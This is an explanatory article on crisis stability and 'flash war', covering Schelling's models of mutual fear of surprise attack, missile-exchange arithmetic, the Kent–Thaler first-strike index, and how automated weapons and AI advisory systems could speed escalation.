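# Crisis Stability and Flash War: First-Strike Fears from the Cold War to Machine-Speed Conflict

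## What do crisis stability and flash war mean?

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis has a strong incentive to attack first. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s to think about nuclear forces, and analysts have since applied it to other weapons. A flash war is a war that interacting automated systems start or escalate faster than people can intervene. No flash war has happened yet, and the phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons in the 2010s. The idea combines an old worry that two sides might attack out of fear with a newer one about the speed of machines.

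Suppose two states, A and B, have quarrelled over an island and put their forces on alert. Each has 100 nuclear missiles at sites the other has mapped, and each missile carries three warheads. If A moves first, it can fire 40 missiles, destroy 80 of B's on the ground and have 60 left against B's 20. If B moves first, the figures reverse. Neither government wants a war over the island, but both know that whichever side fires first would have the advantage.

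A's opening attack would be a first strike, and B's retaliation would be a second strike. Strategists would call A's attack counterforce because it targets B's missiles rather than its cities. The term also covers attacks on command systems. A's first-strike advantage is the difference between how it fares if it strikes first (60 missiles against 20) and how it fares if B does (20 against 60).

That advantage may be worth less than it looks, because B's 20 remaining missiles carry 60 warheads, which could wreck most of A's cities. Weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate make up a second-strike force. In a 2017 talk to American physicists, the nonproliferation researcher Joshua Pollack described two ways to achieve this survivability. Concrete silos make a missile hard to destroy, while mobility and stealth make it hard to find. If B moved its missiles to submarines, A couldn't target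 them and would have much less reason to attack.

If A attacks tonight because it believes B will attack tomorrow, A is preempting. If A attacks because B's arms buildup will leave A outmatched in five years, A is fighting a preventive war. Preemption happens during a crisis, while a preventive war can begin without one. A's evidence that B is about to attack can be circular, because B may be preparing in response to A's own preparations.

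B can also protect missiles that it cannot hide by launching on warning, which means firing them after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads land, so that A's warheads hit empty silos. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine can take less than ten minutes. B needs part of that time to detect the attack, check the report and send orders. The rest is decision time, the time between a warning and the last moment when B's leaders can still choose a response. Readiness to launch on warning should discourage A from attacking, but, as Pollack points out, it also creates a risk that a false warning will start a nuclear war.

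### Crisis, arms-race and strategic stability

Arms-race stability is the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. Both it and crisis stability weaken when a state fears losing its missiles to an attack. That state may fire its missiles or raise their alert level within minutes or days, or it can buy more over years.

A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Suppose B doubles its force to 200 missiles. A's 40-missile attack would now leave B with about 120, so B can safely wait. But A now faces 600 warheads instead of 300, which gives it good reason to start building too. Submarines would have served B better, particularly if their missiles were too inaccurate to hit A's silos. Armed forces do not always choose the calming option, though. Pollack notes that because their job is to prepare to fight, they tend to improve accuracy, which raises the chances of a successful first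 strike.

"Strategic stability" usually means crisis stability and arms-race stability together. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) uses this definition as its baseline and credits the wording to Edward Warner, an American arms-control official. The definition is one of the narrowest and is close to a 1990 US-Soviet joint statement. Others use the phrase to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states, or a generally peaceful international order. American officials mostly keep to the narrow sense, while Russian officials use all three. Some Chinese scholars doubt that the concept fits two powers of unequal strength. People who disagree about whether missile defence harms "strategic stability" may therefore be using different definitions.

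The term "crisis stability" is also somewhat ambiguous. Suppose B is losing a conventional war for the island and fires one nuclear weapon to make A stop, not because it fears that A is about to use one. A loose definition counts this as crisis instability because B had an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but a strict definition requires that incentive to come from fear of the other side's attack. The strict definition is more useful because the two situations need different remedies. Survivable missiles and reliable warning would calm a state that fears a first strike but do little for one that is losing a conventional war.

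Crisis stability also depends on more than the number of missiles each side has. CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, observes that American and Soviet experts generally understood it as "first strike stability" between their strategic nuclear forces. Analysts can calculate the effects of silo hardness and missile accuracy, but not those of panic, bad advice or garbled messages, any of which could push a government into a war it would have avoided based on those calculations alone.

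### Four routes to a war nobody planned

A and B could end up in a war that neither set out to start, through preemption out of fear, an accident, inadvertent escalation, or automated systems reacting to each other.

Fear can lead a country to strike first even when the radars work, the officers obey orders, and the leaders on both sides reason sensibly from what they know. If country A suspects that country B may strike, and B knows this, B sees that A has a motive to strike first. That strengthens B's own motive, and A can work this out in turn. The economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral in 1958, arguing that it could build up a temptation to strike that was too weak by itself to cause an attack.

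An accidental war requires a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorised act. For example, a warning computer may show missiles that do not exist, or a commander may fire without permission. A false alarm is easy to confuse with preemption, because in both cases leaders attack believing the enemy has left them no choice. In a false alarm that belief comes from a fault, whereas a preempting government bases it on the enemy's real fears and preparations. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) includes a version with newer technology, in which a system for predicting conflict or planning strategy gives a faulty warning of imminent attack.

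Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not intend or foresee the effect on its enemy. The act can be quite ordinary. For example, country A might move its mobile missiles out of their garrisons so that country B cannot destroy them there, but B sees missiles moving into firing positions. CISSM notes more generally that seemingly routine preparations for a possible war can interfere with governments' political efforts to prevent it.

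Such misreadings are more likely when the same equipment serves two purposes. American missile defences rely heavily on sensors in space, and Pollack considers an adversary that fears these defences would stop its retaliation. In a crisis, it might be tempted to blind them by attacking the satellites. But such satellites also provide early warning of nuclear attack, so an attack meant to protect the adversary's ability to retaliate would also deprive the Americans of some of their warning, as they would expect to happen just before a first strike. Missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads pose a similar problem, since an attack on them looks like an attack on the nuclear force whichever warheads they are carrying.

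Escalation through automated systems differs from inadvertent escalation because nobody has to order the fatal act when it happens. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* gives the example of border patrol systems that accidentally start firing on one another, which may lead governments to begin or widen a war. This can happen even if neither system is broken. Both sides' guns may follow a rule to return fire, which may have looked prudent to the people who approved it, but neither side could test how the two systems would interact. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, makes this point about stock trading, where rivals are unlikely to show each other their algorithms, which raises the risk that their programs will interact in ways nobody anticipated.

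### What "flash war" covers

Strictly, "flash war" refers only to the route through automated systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a scenario in which several nations automate their defences and an error triggers a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks that happens "too quickly for humans to step in". In that account, an accident starts the fighting and the systems' reactions to each other turn it into a war. The routes can therefore combine, and a war that began between machines could also end in preemption, once leaders on both sides woke to find shooting under way and had to guess what would come next. The distinguishing feature of a flash war is the middle period, when the fighting grows before anyone has had time to decide anything.

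A flash war can be fought without guns or missiles. *Flash Wars*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), describes a chain reaction in which each automated system's response sets off the next system. It treats cyberspace as the extreme case, because no physical limits slow the chain reaction there.

Many writers use the term more loosely, for almost any war that AI has sped up. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) opens with a fictional "flash war" between the United States and China. At 4.35 in the morning, a fishing boat hits and sinks a Chinese vessel in the South China Sea. Both countries have AI systems that advise their leaders but cannot fire lethal weapons. The Chinese system can, however, raise the readiness of logistics, cyber and space forces by itself. The American system detects this activity and assesses that China may be considering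 a lightning strike, so American leaders order a show of force. The Chinese system then assesses this as preparation for an attack. Expecting that attack at any moment, Chinese leaders authorise a preemptive strike at 5.20. By 6.24, a limited nuclear exchange has killed millions.

People approved every strike in this story, and they had 45 minutes between the collision and the decision to attack, so it was not a flash war by the strict definition. It is closer to Schelling's spiral, with software on each side interpreting the other side's precautions and recommending a response. The looser usage has some justification, since the fictional leaders understood little of what was driving them to war, but it uses one name for two different dangers. A rule that a person must approve each attack would deal with the danger that machines will act before anyone can decide. It would not deal with the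 danger in the story, where the leaders already had such a rule.

### Human in, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort weapons by how much control a person has over each engagement, meaning an attack on a particular target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, takes its three categories from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Scharre uses the same categories.

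A weapon system with a human in the loop attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. For example, a person selects a radar as the target for the HARM, an American missile, which then homes in on the radar's signals.

With a human on the loop, the system selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft approaching a ship, works like this in its automatic mode. Once a person decides to switch that mode on, Price and colleagues write, the gun engages anything it detects as a target, friend or enemy, unless the crew intervene. The level of human control therefore depends on the mode as well as the hardware.

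With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve an engagement or halt it in time. Israel's Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar, then dives into it without a specific human order. It attacks the same kind of target as the HARM, but the person who launches it does not choose which radar it will hit. Such weapons have become less unusual since Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with drones that were beyond their operators' control and used AI to find fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone went off course and killed three civilians who were running for shelter.

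Whether a supervisor is "on" or "out of" the loop depends on how much time they have to intervene. They have to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act, and a fast system may do a great deal of damage meanwhile. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed, where giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel is "merely the illusion of control". A ship's crew are on the loop if they could stop their gun after one mistaken burst, but they are out of it in practice if the gun would empty its magazine before they understood what was happening, even with the off switch in reach.

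None of these levels requires a weapon to be intelligent. A thermostat runs out of the loop when its owner leaves the house, and an old-fashioned mine needs no computer. The levels also don't cover the advice that machines give people. The leaders in the fictional war of 2024 were in the loop throughout, but they suffered from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

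US policy does not require any one level of human control. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the requirement for a human in the loop a myth, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. People also still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the official definitions.

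## How can two sides that want peace come to attack out of fear?

In the mid-1950s the United States relied on bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons, and most of the bombers stood on airfields that Soviet planners could locate. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, studied how those bombers would fare if the Soviet Union attacked first. Many might never take off, which would leave the United States with a second-strike force much weaker than its full fleet. In a 1959 article he called the balance of terror between the superpowers "delicate".

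American commanders responded by putting a third of the bombers on alert in November 1957. In April 1958 the Soviet government publicly protested about American bomber flights, so a precaution the Americans had taken out of fear was now frightening the Soviets. Later that year delegates from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss technical safeguards against surprise attack. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) reports that Thomas Schelling recalled this conference when explaining how he came to think about stability, and said Wohlstetter's article had profoundly influenced him.

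RAND published Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* in 1958, and he reprinted it as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It begins with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and either belief gives the burglar a reason to fire first.

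People can panic in such a situation. Schelling wanted to know whether suspicion could spiral in the same way between two sides that calculated correctly.

### When striking first costs less than waiting

In the earlier example, states A and B are quarreling over an island. Suppose A's leaders judge every outcome by how much it harms A, and peace does no harm. Attacking first would do A an amount of harm F, which includes any damage from B's surviving missiles. Being struck first would do more harm, S. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will attack.

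If A attacks, it pays F for certain. If A waits, it pays S with probability p and otherwise pays nothing, so waiting costs pS on average. A does better by attacking when

pS > F, which is the same as p > F/S.

The condition p > F/S is a special case of a rule that Schelling put in a footnote. His rule compares the odds of an enemy attack, p/(1 − p), with the loss from attacking an enemy who would have held back, divided by the loss from holding back when the enemy attacks. Here the first loss is F, and the second is S − F because A loses S when it could have lost F. Attacking is worthwhile when p/(1 − p) is greater than F/(S − F), which simplifies to p > F/S.

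Suppose A's loss is 100 if B strikes first (S) and 60 if A strikes first (F). A should attack if it puts the probability of B's attack above 0.6. At an estimate of 0.7, A's average loss is 70 if it waits and 60 if it attacks. Suppose B then moves most of its missiles to submarines, so that A would suffer nearly as much whoever fired first. F rises to 95, and the threshold rises to 0.95. Even a government that is 90 per cent sure of an attack should then wait, since its average loss is 90 if it waits and 95 if it attacks.

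The quantity S − F is A's first-strike advantage, which is 40 in the first case and 5 in the second. The threshold depends on the size of this advantage relative to S. If war did ten times as much damage to A, with F at 600 and S at 1,000, the threshold would still be 0.6. More destructive weapons may deter governments from fighting for an island, but they don't by themselves give a frightened government a reason to wait.

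F is above zero throughout, so A prefers peace even to a successful attack. Whether A attacks therefore depends on p, and p depends on B, which is making the same calculation about A.

### Schelling's first game

Schelling first modelled this as a game in which both sides choose at the same time whether to attack. Each cell gives A's result, then B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B waits | B attacks |
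|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides, but each has a fixed probability of attacking when it should not. Schelling left the reason open. A side might be irrational, secretly prefer war, or send off its forces by mistake. Both sides know both probabilities, and each knows that the other knows them.

If both probabilities are 0.2 and A and B each decide to wait, each has an expected payoff of 0.64, because there is a 64 per cent chance that neither attacks, and the chances of surprising the enemy and of being surprised cancel out. Attacking an opponent who has decided to wait has an expected payoff of only 0.4. Both sides therefore wait, and each side's probability of attacking stays at 0.2.

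If B's probability rises to 0.8 while A's stays at 0.2, A can expect −0.14 from waiting and 0.1 from attacking, so A attacks. B would still prefer that both sides wait, which would give it 0.46, compared with 0.4 for a surprise attack. But B can work out that A will attack, so B attacks too.

With these pay-offs, mutual fear adds nothing to the two probabilities if both are below 0.5, but war is certain if either is above it. Schelling had expected something like a multiplier, with a danger of 0.2 growing to 0.3 and then 0.4 as each side worried about the other's worry, but he found no such middle range. When both sides can see that the basic risk gives neither a reason to preempt, neither has reason to fear preemption, so the chain of suspicion never starts. He got the same all-or-nothing result in a version where the sides took turns to decide, with each turn standing for one more cycle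 of "he thinks I think".

That result depends on what each player expects the other to do. If A is sure that B will attack, A's best reply is to attack too, so if both expect an attack, attacking is the best choice for each. Schelling assumed that players who see that peace is best for both will settle on it. He admitted that this was questionable when peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, because one side might then attack just to be safe.

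The game also shows how a state can gain by being less dangerous. Suppose B has a 0.6 probability of attacking when it shouldn't, and A has a 0.2 probability. A can expect 0.12 if both decide to wait and 0.2 if it attacks a waiting B, so it attacks. B foresees this and attacks too, and both end up with zero. Now suppose A cannot surprise B, so that a lone attack by A is worth nothing. A's expected result from waiting falls to 0.08, but its result from attacking falls to zero, so A waits and both sides are better off. Schelling concluded that a state in A's position should visibly reduce its own ability to surprise B, or even pay to improve B's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

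### Warning systems that make two kinds of mistake

Fear does compound if people shoot from nerves. When the householder looks frightened, the burglar becomes more likely to shoot, which frightens the householder further. Schelling thought a voting body might behave similarly without anyone panicking. If its members need different amounts of evidence before they favour war, more of them will vote for it as the danger grows, and chance absences may decide the result. But he wanted a case that would also fit a single, calm decision-maker, and he found one in the warning systems governments use to detect an attack.

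A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, so that nobody responds, or a seagull for an attacking plane, so that the government attacks an enemy that has done nothing, believing it is retaliating. Better equipment can reduce both errors. With any given equipment, however, reducing one increases the other, because both depend on how much evidence the government requires before it responds. If it requires less, it will miss fewer real attacks but react to more false alarms.

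Suppose A comes to think an attack by B is more likely. A sensible response is to require less evidence of an attack before striking, which makes A more likely to strike by mistake. B sees that A has become more dangerous and lowers its own standard of evidence, which gives A reason to lower its standard further. The chance of war has risen, even though neither government has decided to attack or made an error of reasoning.

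Whether the process stops depends on how strongly each side responds. In an invented example, A's chance of attacking goes up by half a percentage point for every point that B's goes up, and B responds to A in the same way. A new fault in A's radar that adds one point to A's chance will then add half a point to B's, which adds a quarter of a point to A's, and so on. The additions shrink, and A's total increase settles at about 1.33 points. If each side responded with 1.2 points instead of half a point, every addition would be larger than the one before, and the two sides would never settle at a new level. They settle only if the two response rates, multiplied together, come to less than one.

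The same arithmetic appears in Keynesian economics, where one person's spending is another person's income, so extra spending sets off further rounds of spending. The economy settles if each round is smaller than the last. Schelling had built models of this kind in the 1940s, and the historian Benjamin Wilson, whose work Gavin draws on, traces the nuclear idea of stability to them. In this sense, a system is stable if a disturbance dies away. Wohlstetter linked stability to survivable weapons, and Gavin notes that Schelling did not stress this link at first.

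Schelling mentioned an exception to the upward spiral. If B improves its warning as it becomes more nervous, a mistaken attack by A is less likely to catch B unprepared and so would do A more harm. A may then demand stronger evidence before attacking, and its chance of attacking by mistake may fall. The model treats the false-alarm rate as a chance over some fixed period and leaves out how many minutes anyone has to check a report.

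When the spiral settles, it does so at a level both sides would like to lower. Schelling compared the two sides to armed watchmen who patrol the same dark building, each a little too ready to shoot. Both would be safer if they agreed to hesitate. In his model, if the two sides are equally likely to launch a deliberate surprise attack and must accept identical warning systems, their best agreement is to have no warning systems at all. This result holds only if a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. If it were worth more, removing all warning would tempt both sides to attack.

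Such an agreement would be hard to enforce anyway. Inspectors can count radars, but they can't directly check a standard of evidence, which consists of officers' instructions and what they would do in an emergency. Cheating might not be proven until war began. Schelling therefore looked to changes that both sides could observe, such as forces poorly suited to surprise attack, or better warning equipment for both. He warned that better equipment could sometimes make matters worse by leading a government to choose a setting with more false alarms.

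### When neither side knows the other's threshold

Schelling's first game ruled out gradual compounding because both sides could see everything relevant. Real governments seldom know how frightened an enemy would have to be to strike first. The invented example below shows how much that ignorance can matter.

Two governments face each other in a crisis. Each believes there is a probability e that the other will attack whatever happens. If the other is not set on attacking, it wants peace, but it will attack first if it thinks the probability of being attacked is above its threshold, F/S. Only that government knows its threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1.

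Let e be 0.05. Each government first estimates the chance of an attack at 0.05, which is too low to make even the most nervous peaceful government strike first out of fear, so the estimate stays at 0.05.

Now let e be 0.25. A peaceful government whose threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.25 will preempt, and there is a one-in-sixteen chance that a peaceful government has such a threshold. Each side must therefore raise its estimate to 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/16, or about 0.30. At that level governments with thresholds up to 0.30 will preempt too, which takes the estimate to 0.34 and then to 0.38. Above 0.2, each new estimate comes from the previous one, p, by the rule

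new estimate = e + (1 − e) × (p − 0.2)/0.8.

After ten rounds the estimate is about 0.61, after fifty it is about 0.97, and it keeps rising toward 1. Both governments end up attacking, even though each had a three-in-four chance of wanting peace. The rounds are steps of reasoning, so a staff could work through them in an afternoon without receiving any new reports about the enemy.

The outcome changes at 0.2, the lowest threshold that a peaceful government might have. If e is 0.19, the estimate stays at 0.19, but if e is 0.21, it climbs all the way to 1, though more slowly. Under other assumptions, the estimate climbs only partway. For example, e might still be 0.25, but with only three in ten peaceful governments having thresholds spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, while the rest would not preempt below 0.9. The estimate then rises to 0.475 and stops. Schelling had looked for this kind of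 compounding in his first game and failed to find it.

Survivable forces help by raising the lowest thresholds. If every peaceful government had a threshold of at least 0.5, an e of 0.25 would not frighten any of them into attacking. But A would need to know that B's missiles were safe as well as its own.

### Stability and leverage

The Texas National Security Review's *Strategic Stability* (2026), an issue of essays on whether the concept can survive new military technology, contains several challenges to this way of thinking. Gavin's essay begins with Schelling. In July 1961 President Kennedy was preparing for a possible war over West Berlin, a Western enclave about a hundred miles inside East Germany that NATO could not hold with conventional forces. Schelling sent him a memo on how to use nuclear weapons if that became necessary. It advised choosing targets for the message that striking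 them would send to Soviet leaders, to raise the risk for both sides until Moscow backed down. Gavin argues that this would have required the United States to be ready for a demonstration strike on Soviet territory.

Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought the plan would fail. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans then twelve, until somebody stopped sending messages and took the advantages of a first strike. At about the same time, Schelling published a book with Morton Halperin on how arms control could reduce the danger of a war that neither side wanted. Gavin sees a contradiction between calming fears of attack and exploiting them, and argues that American policy contained the same contradiction for decades.

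The threshold offers a partial reply. A threat of the kind Schelling recommended raises p, the enemy's estimate that an attack is coming, but survivable forces raise F/S, the level p must reach before the enemy preempts. If a show of force lifts Soviet leaders' estimate from 0.05 to 0.5, they should still wait if their threshold is 0.95, but not if it is 0.4. A state that intends to frighten its opponent therefore has a particular reason to leave that opponent's forces secure. Nitze's worry remains, because nobody can be sure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil would raise the estimate to 0.5 and not to 0.99.

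A government can in theory reconcile brinkmanship with stability, but the reply fails for the United States because it was also trying to acquire the means to disarm its opponent. American leaders had promised to defend Western Europe, and West Germany in particular, against larger conventional armies. Gavin argues that to make this promise believable without letting West Germany acquire its own bomb, Washington needed a strategy based on counterforce and on being ready to strike first. It kept investing in accurate missiles such as the MX and the Trident D-5 after the 1972 treaties that limited missile defences and long-range missiles. Such weapons threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, which lowers its threshold for striking first and raises its estimate of the chance that it will be attacked.

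### Politics, psychology and the size of the gap

Gavin also doubts that military technology deserves so much attention. Washington and Moscow eased their conflict over Europe in 1963 through largely unspoken bargains. The United States would keep West Germany from acquiring an independent nuclear force, and the Soviet Union would drop its demands on West Berlin. The United States had a large nuclear advantage at the time, so by the usual standards the balance was unstable. But relations worsened in the 1970s, after the two sides had accepted mutual vulnerability. Gavin takes this as evidence that political aims matter more than the characteristics of weapons.

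In the invented crisis above, a political settlement would lower e, the chance that the other side will attack regardless. Cutting e from 0.25 to 0.05 prevents the climb just as well as raising every threshold above 0.25 would. Gavin's history is a good reason to try diplomacy first, and it fits the mathematics of mutual fear. But a settlement can collapse within weeks, while a submarine fleet lasts for decades, so protecting weapons still matters when diplomacy fails to prevent a crisis.

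Another objection is to the assumption that leaders are rational, which Trinkunas and Lin (2026) call untenable in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. They cite psychological research showing that people depart from careful calculation in large and systematic ways, especially when rushed or surprised. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) names four biases that affect such decisions, including overconfidence and the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take and how much can go wrong. She expects these biases to matter most in newer nuclear states with personal rule, where institutions and public opinion restrain the leader less.

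Schelling anticipated part of this. He called rational behaviour a productive assumption for building theory and left it to later judgement whether the theory described real people. His first game also allows for irrational attacks, and his example of the frightened burglar doesn't depend on calculation. The psychological findings mostly point to a greater danger. An overconfident leader who expects a loss of 60 from striking first, when the actual loss would be 95, will wrongly attack at an estimate of 0.7. The findings do more to undermine the reassuring half of the theory, which holds that secure forces will lead a frightened government to wait. The government will wait only if its leader understands that the forces are secure.

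Strategists have disagreed since the 1950s about how much protection is enough. Wohlstetter thought that a stable balance took constant effort. Others held that a few survivable weapons would deter anyone. Gavin asks why, if that was true, the superpowers needed elaborate treaties to preserve the balance. His example is Galosh, a Soviet missile defence system. Stability doctrine treated such defences as dangerous because they could weaken retaliation, but few American experts expected Galosh to work, and Gavin suggests that the United States might have done better to let the Soviet Union waste its money. In terms of the threshold, the two camps disagreed about how far F falls below S, and analysts later built indexes to estimate that gap.

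New weapons could increase the advantage of striking first. Trinkunas and Lin write that AI-assisted surveillance, combined with long-range drones and very fast missiles, might expose mobile launchers and submarines that were once safe. An attacker using only conventional weapons might also expect the victim to hesitate before launching a nuclear response, which would make a first strike seem even less risky. But the defender could feed false data to the same surveillance systems. If the attacker could not tell real launchers from decoys, it would have to allow for retaliation from every missile it might have missed.

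## How did analysts measure the temptation to strike first?

To weigh striking first against waiting, a government needs an estimate of the harm from each. Analysts could not measure fear directly, so they counted missiles and estimated how many would survive an attack. To help judge proposals for arms inspection, *Stability*, an early American paper since declassified, modelled surprise missile attacks and the retaliation that would follow. By the late 1980s, analysts at RAND had turned such calculations into an index.

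### A missile exchange

Suppose states A and B each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile. A warhead aimed at a silo has a 0.8 probability of destroying the missile inside. If A aims two warheads at each silo, a missile survives only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The attack takes 200 warheads, so A fires 20 missiles and leaves B with about 4.

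Now suppose each missile carries a single warhead. A can aim only one warhead at each silo, and even that takes its whole force.

| | Ten warheads per missile | One warhead per missile |
|---|---|---|
| **A fires** | 20 missiles | 100 missiles |
| **A keeps** | 80 missiles, 800 warheads | nothing |
| **B keeps** | about 4 missiles, 40 warheads | about 20 missiles, 20 warheads |

If each missile carries ten warheads, A has 20 times as many warheads as B after the attack. If each carries one, A uses up all its missiles and B still has some. A smaller attack doesn't help, because 50 single-warhead missiles would destroy about 40, leaving A with 50 missiles and B with 60. If a missile carries *m* warheads, each aimed at a different silo and each with a probability *p* of destroying it, one attacking missile destroys *mp* enemy missiles on average. That is 8 with ten warheads per missile and 0.8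 with one. An attacker gains an advantage over an equal enemy only when *mp* is greater than 1.

These calculations assume that B does not launch on warning and that A's warheads fail independently. If a single guidance fault could make them all miss, sending two to each silo would be little better than sending one.

Multiple warheads thus made a silo missile both a better weapon for a first strike and a better target for one. In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission, a panel advising President Reagan, recommended putting 100 MX missiles in silos with ten warheads each, and the United States eventually deployed 50. At the same 0.8 probability, 100 Soviet warheads would destroy about 48 of those 50 missiles and the 480 warheads on them. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general then at RAND, thought the commission's paper was a political masterpiece, but he wrote in his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About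 America's Defense*, that the deployment reduced stability. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy supported removing the extra warheads from American land-based missiles to reduce the incentives for either side to strike first (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

Submarines change the result more than additional silos would. If B also has 400 warheads at sea, A's attack leaves it with 440 warheads instead of 40. The submarines have to be at sea, though. Kent ranked submarines in port as the most rewarding targets for a first strike, ahead of bombers on the ground and missiles in silos, and ranked the ocean areas where submarines patrol among the least rewarding.

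A treaty that limits each side to 100 missiles would allow both of the forces in the table. Kent saw this flaw in the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which limited missiles and bombers but did little to limit how much those weapons could destroy. He and two colleagues proposed a limit on "weapon stations" instead. A missile's station count depended on its size or on the number of warheads its owner had tested on it, whichever gave the higher figure. The Soviet SS-18 counted as 10 warheads under SALT but would have counted as 20 stations. Reagan endorsed the plan in 1983. Soviet negotiators then walked out of the talks over new American missiles in Europe, and as far as Kent knew, no treaty used his counting method.

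Cutting the number of missiles may not help either. If A and B both went from 100 ten-warhead missiles to 50, A could fire ten and destroy all but about two of B's, leaving B with 20 warheads for retaliation instead of 40. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) likewise concluded in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* that merely reducing American and Soviet forces would do little for stability and might harm it, because the types of weapon and where they were based mattered more than the total.

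### The Kent–Thaler index

Counts of surviving missiles don't show how much damage a war would do. Kent and his colleague David Thaler tried to include that damage in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). Planners had usually asked whether an attack would leave the Soviet Union worse off than peace would. Kent thought that in a deep crisis leaders on both sides might instead make Schelling's comparison between striking first and being struck.

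The method starts with each side's "value", meaning its population, war industry, leadership and forces for fighting abroad. Kent and Thaler drew a curve for each country showing what share of its value a given number of warheads could destroy. The curves flatten because an attacker hits the best targets first. They estimated that 2,000 warheads could destroy 80 per cent of American value but only about 55 per cent of Soviet value, which was more spread out.

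They then defined the cost of a nuclear war to side A as

cost to A = D(A) + 0.3 × (1 − D(B)),

where D(A) is the share of A's value that the war destroys and D(B) is the share of B's. The second term counts the damage that A fails to do to B, at less than a third of the weight. Kent chose the 0.3 himself, and anyone who disagreed could put in another figure. If both sides lose 70 per cent of their value, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The cost reaches zero only if a side destroys everything the enemy has and suffers no damage itself, so no war can be better than peace.

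Each side has one cost if it strikes first and another if it strikes second. The index divides the first by the second for each side and multiplies the two results:

index = (A's cost if first ÷ A's cost if second) × (B's cost if first ÷ B's cost if second).

An index of 1 means neither side gains anything by going first, and an index of 0 means at least one side could strike first without losing anything.

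This example uses the silo forces with ten warheads per missile. It assumes that 800 warheads would destroy 80 per cent of either country's value and 40 would destroy 20 per cent. These damage figures are invented. The side that strikes first has a cost of 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.26, and the side that strikes second has a cost of 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.80, or 1.04. The ratio of the first cost to the second is 0.25 for both countries, so the index is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06.

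If each country now has 400 warheads at sea, the attacker has 1,200 warheads after a first strike, enough to destroy 85 per cent of the victim's value. The victim has 440, enough to destroy 70 per cent of the attacker's. The costs become about 0.75 for striking first and 0.94 for striking second. The ratio rises to 0.79 and the index to 0.63.

Each ratio is the threshold F/S from Schelling's problem, calculated using Kent's definition of cost. With silos alone, a government has reason to attack once it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 25 per cent, but with submarines that threshold rises to 79 per cent. Nearly all of the change comes from the cost of striking first, which almost triples, while the victim of a first strike is barely better off than before.

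Multiplying the ratios loses some information. An index of 0.25 could mean that both sides have a ratio of 0.5, or that one has a ratio of 0.25 and the other has no reason to strike first. The index can also be high when one side is in great danger. In Kent's calculations, it stayed fairly high when only one superpower had strong missile defences, because the undefended country would suffer terribly whether it struck first or second, and so had no reason to strike first.

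Some of the results surprised Kent's team. The American and Soviet forces of the 1980s were quite stable, since each side could retaliate heavily even from its peacetime posture. The index rose when submarines went to sea, mobile missiles left their garrisons and bombers stood ready to take off, although many people thought that putting forces on alert made war more likely. Even some cheating on treaties could raise it, because if each side knew that the other had extra missiles but not where they were, neither could destroy them. The team decided not to emphasise that finding because Kent already had trouble winning support for his approach. One of his arms control proposals was meant to get the Soviet Union to make its forces less vulnerable, and in about 1985 a government working group complained that it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviet Union to do so.

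Kent used the index to compare one set of forces with another and did not think it showed how stable a given situation was. He used "first-strike stability" more narrowly than most writers, to mean the part of crisis stability that depends on weapons and how ready they are. He did not believe anyone could quantify the other parts, such as stress and misjudged intentions.

### What leaders might believe

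Davis (1989), another RAND analyst, thought those omitted factors mattered more than the weapons. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, he first wrote short stories that led plausibly to a nuclear first strike. He then checked their reasoning against research on how people make mistakes and sorted the results into a tree of possible paths to an attack.

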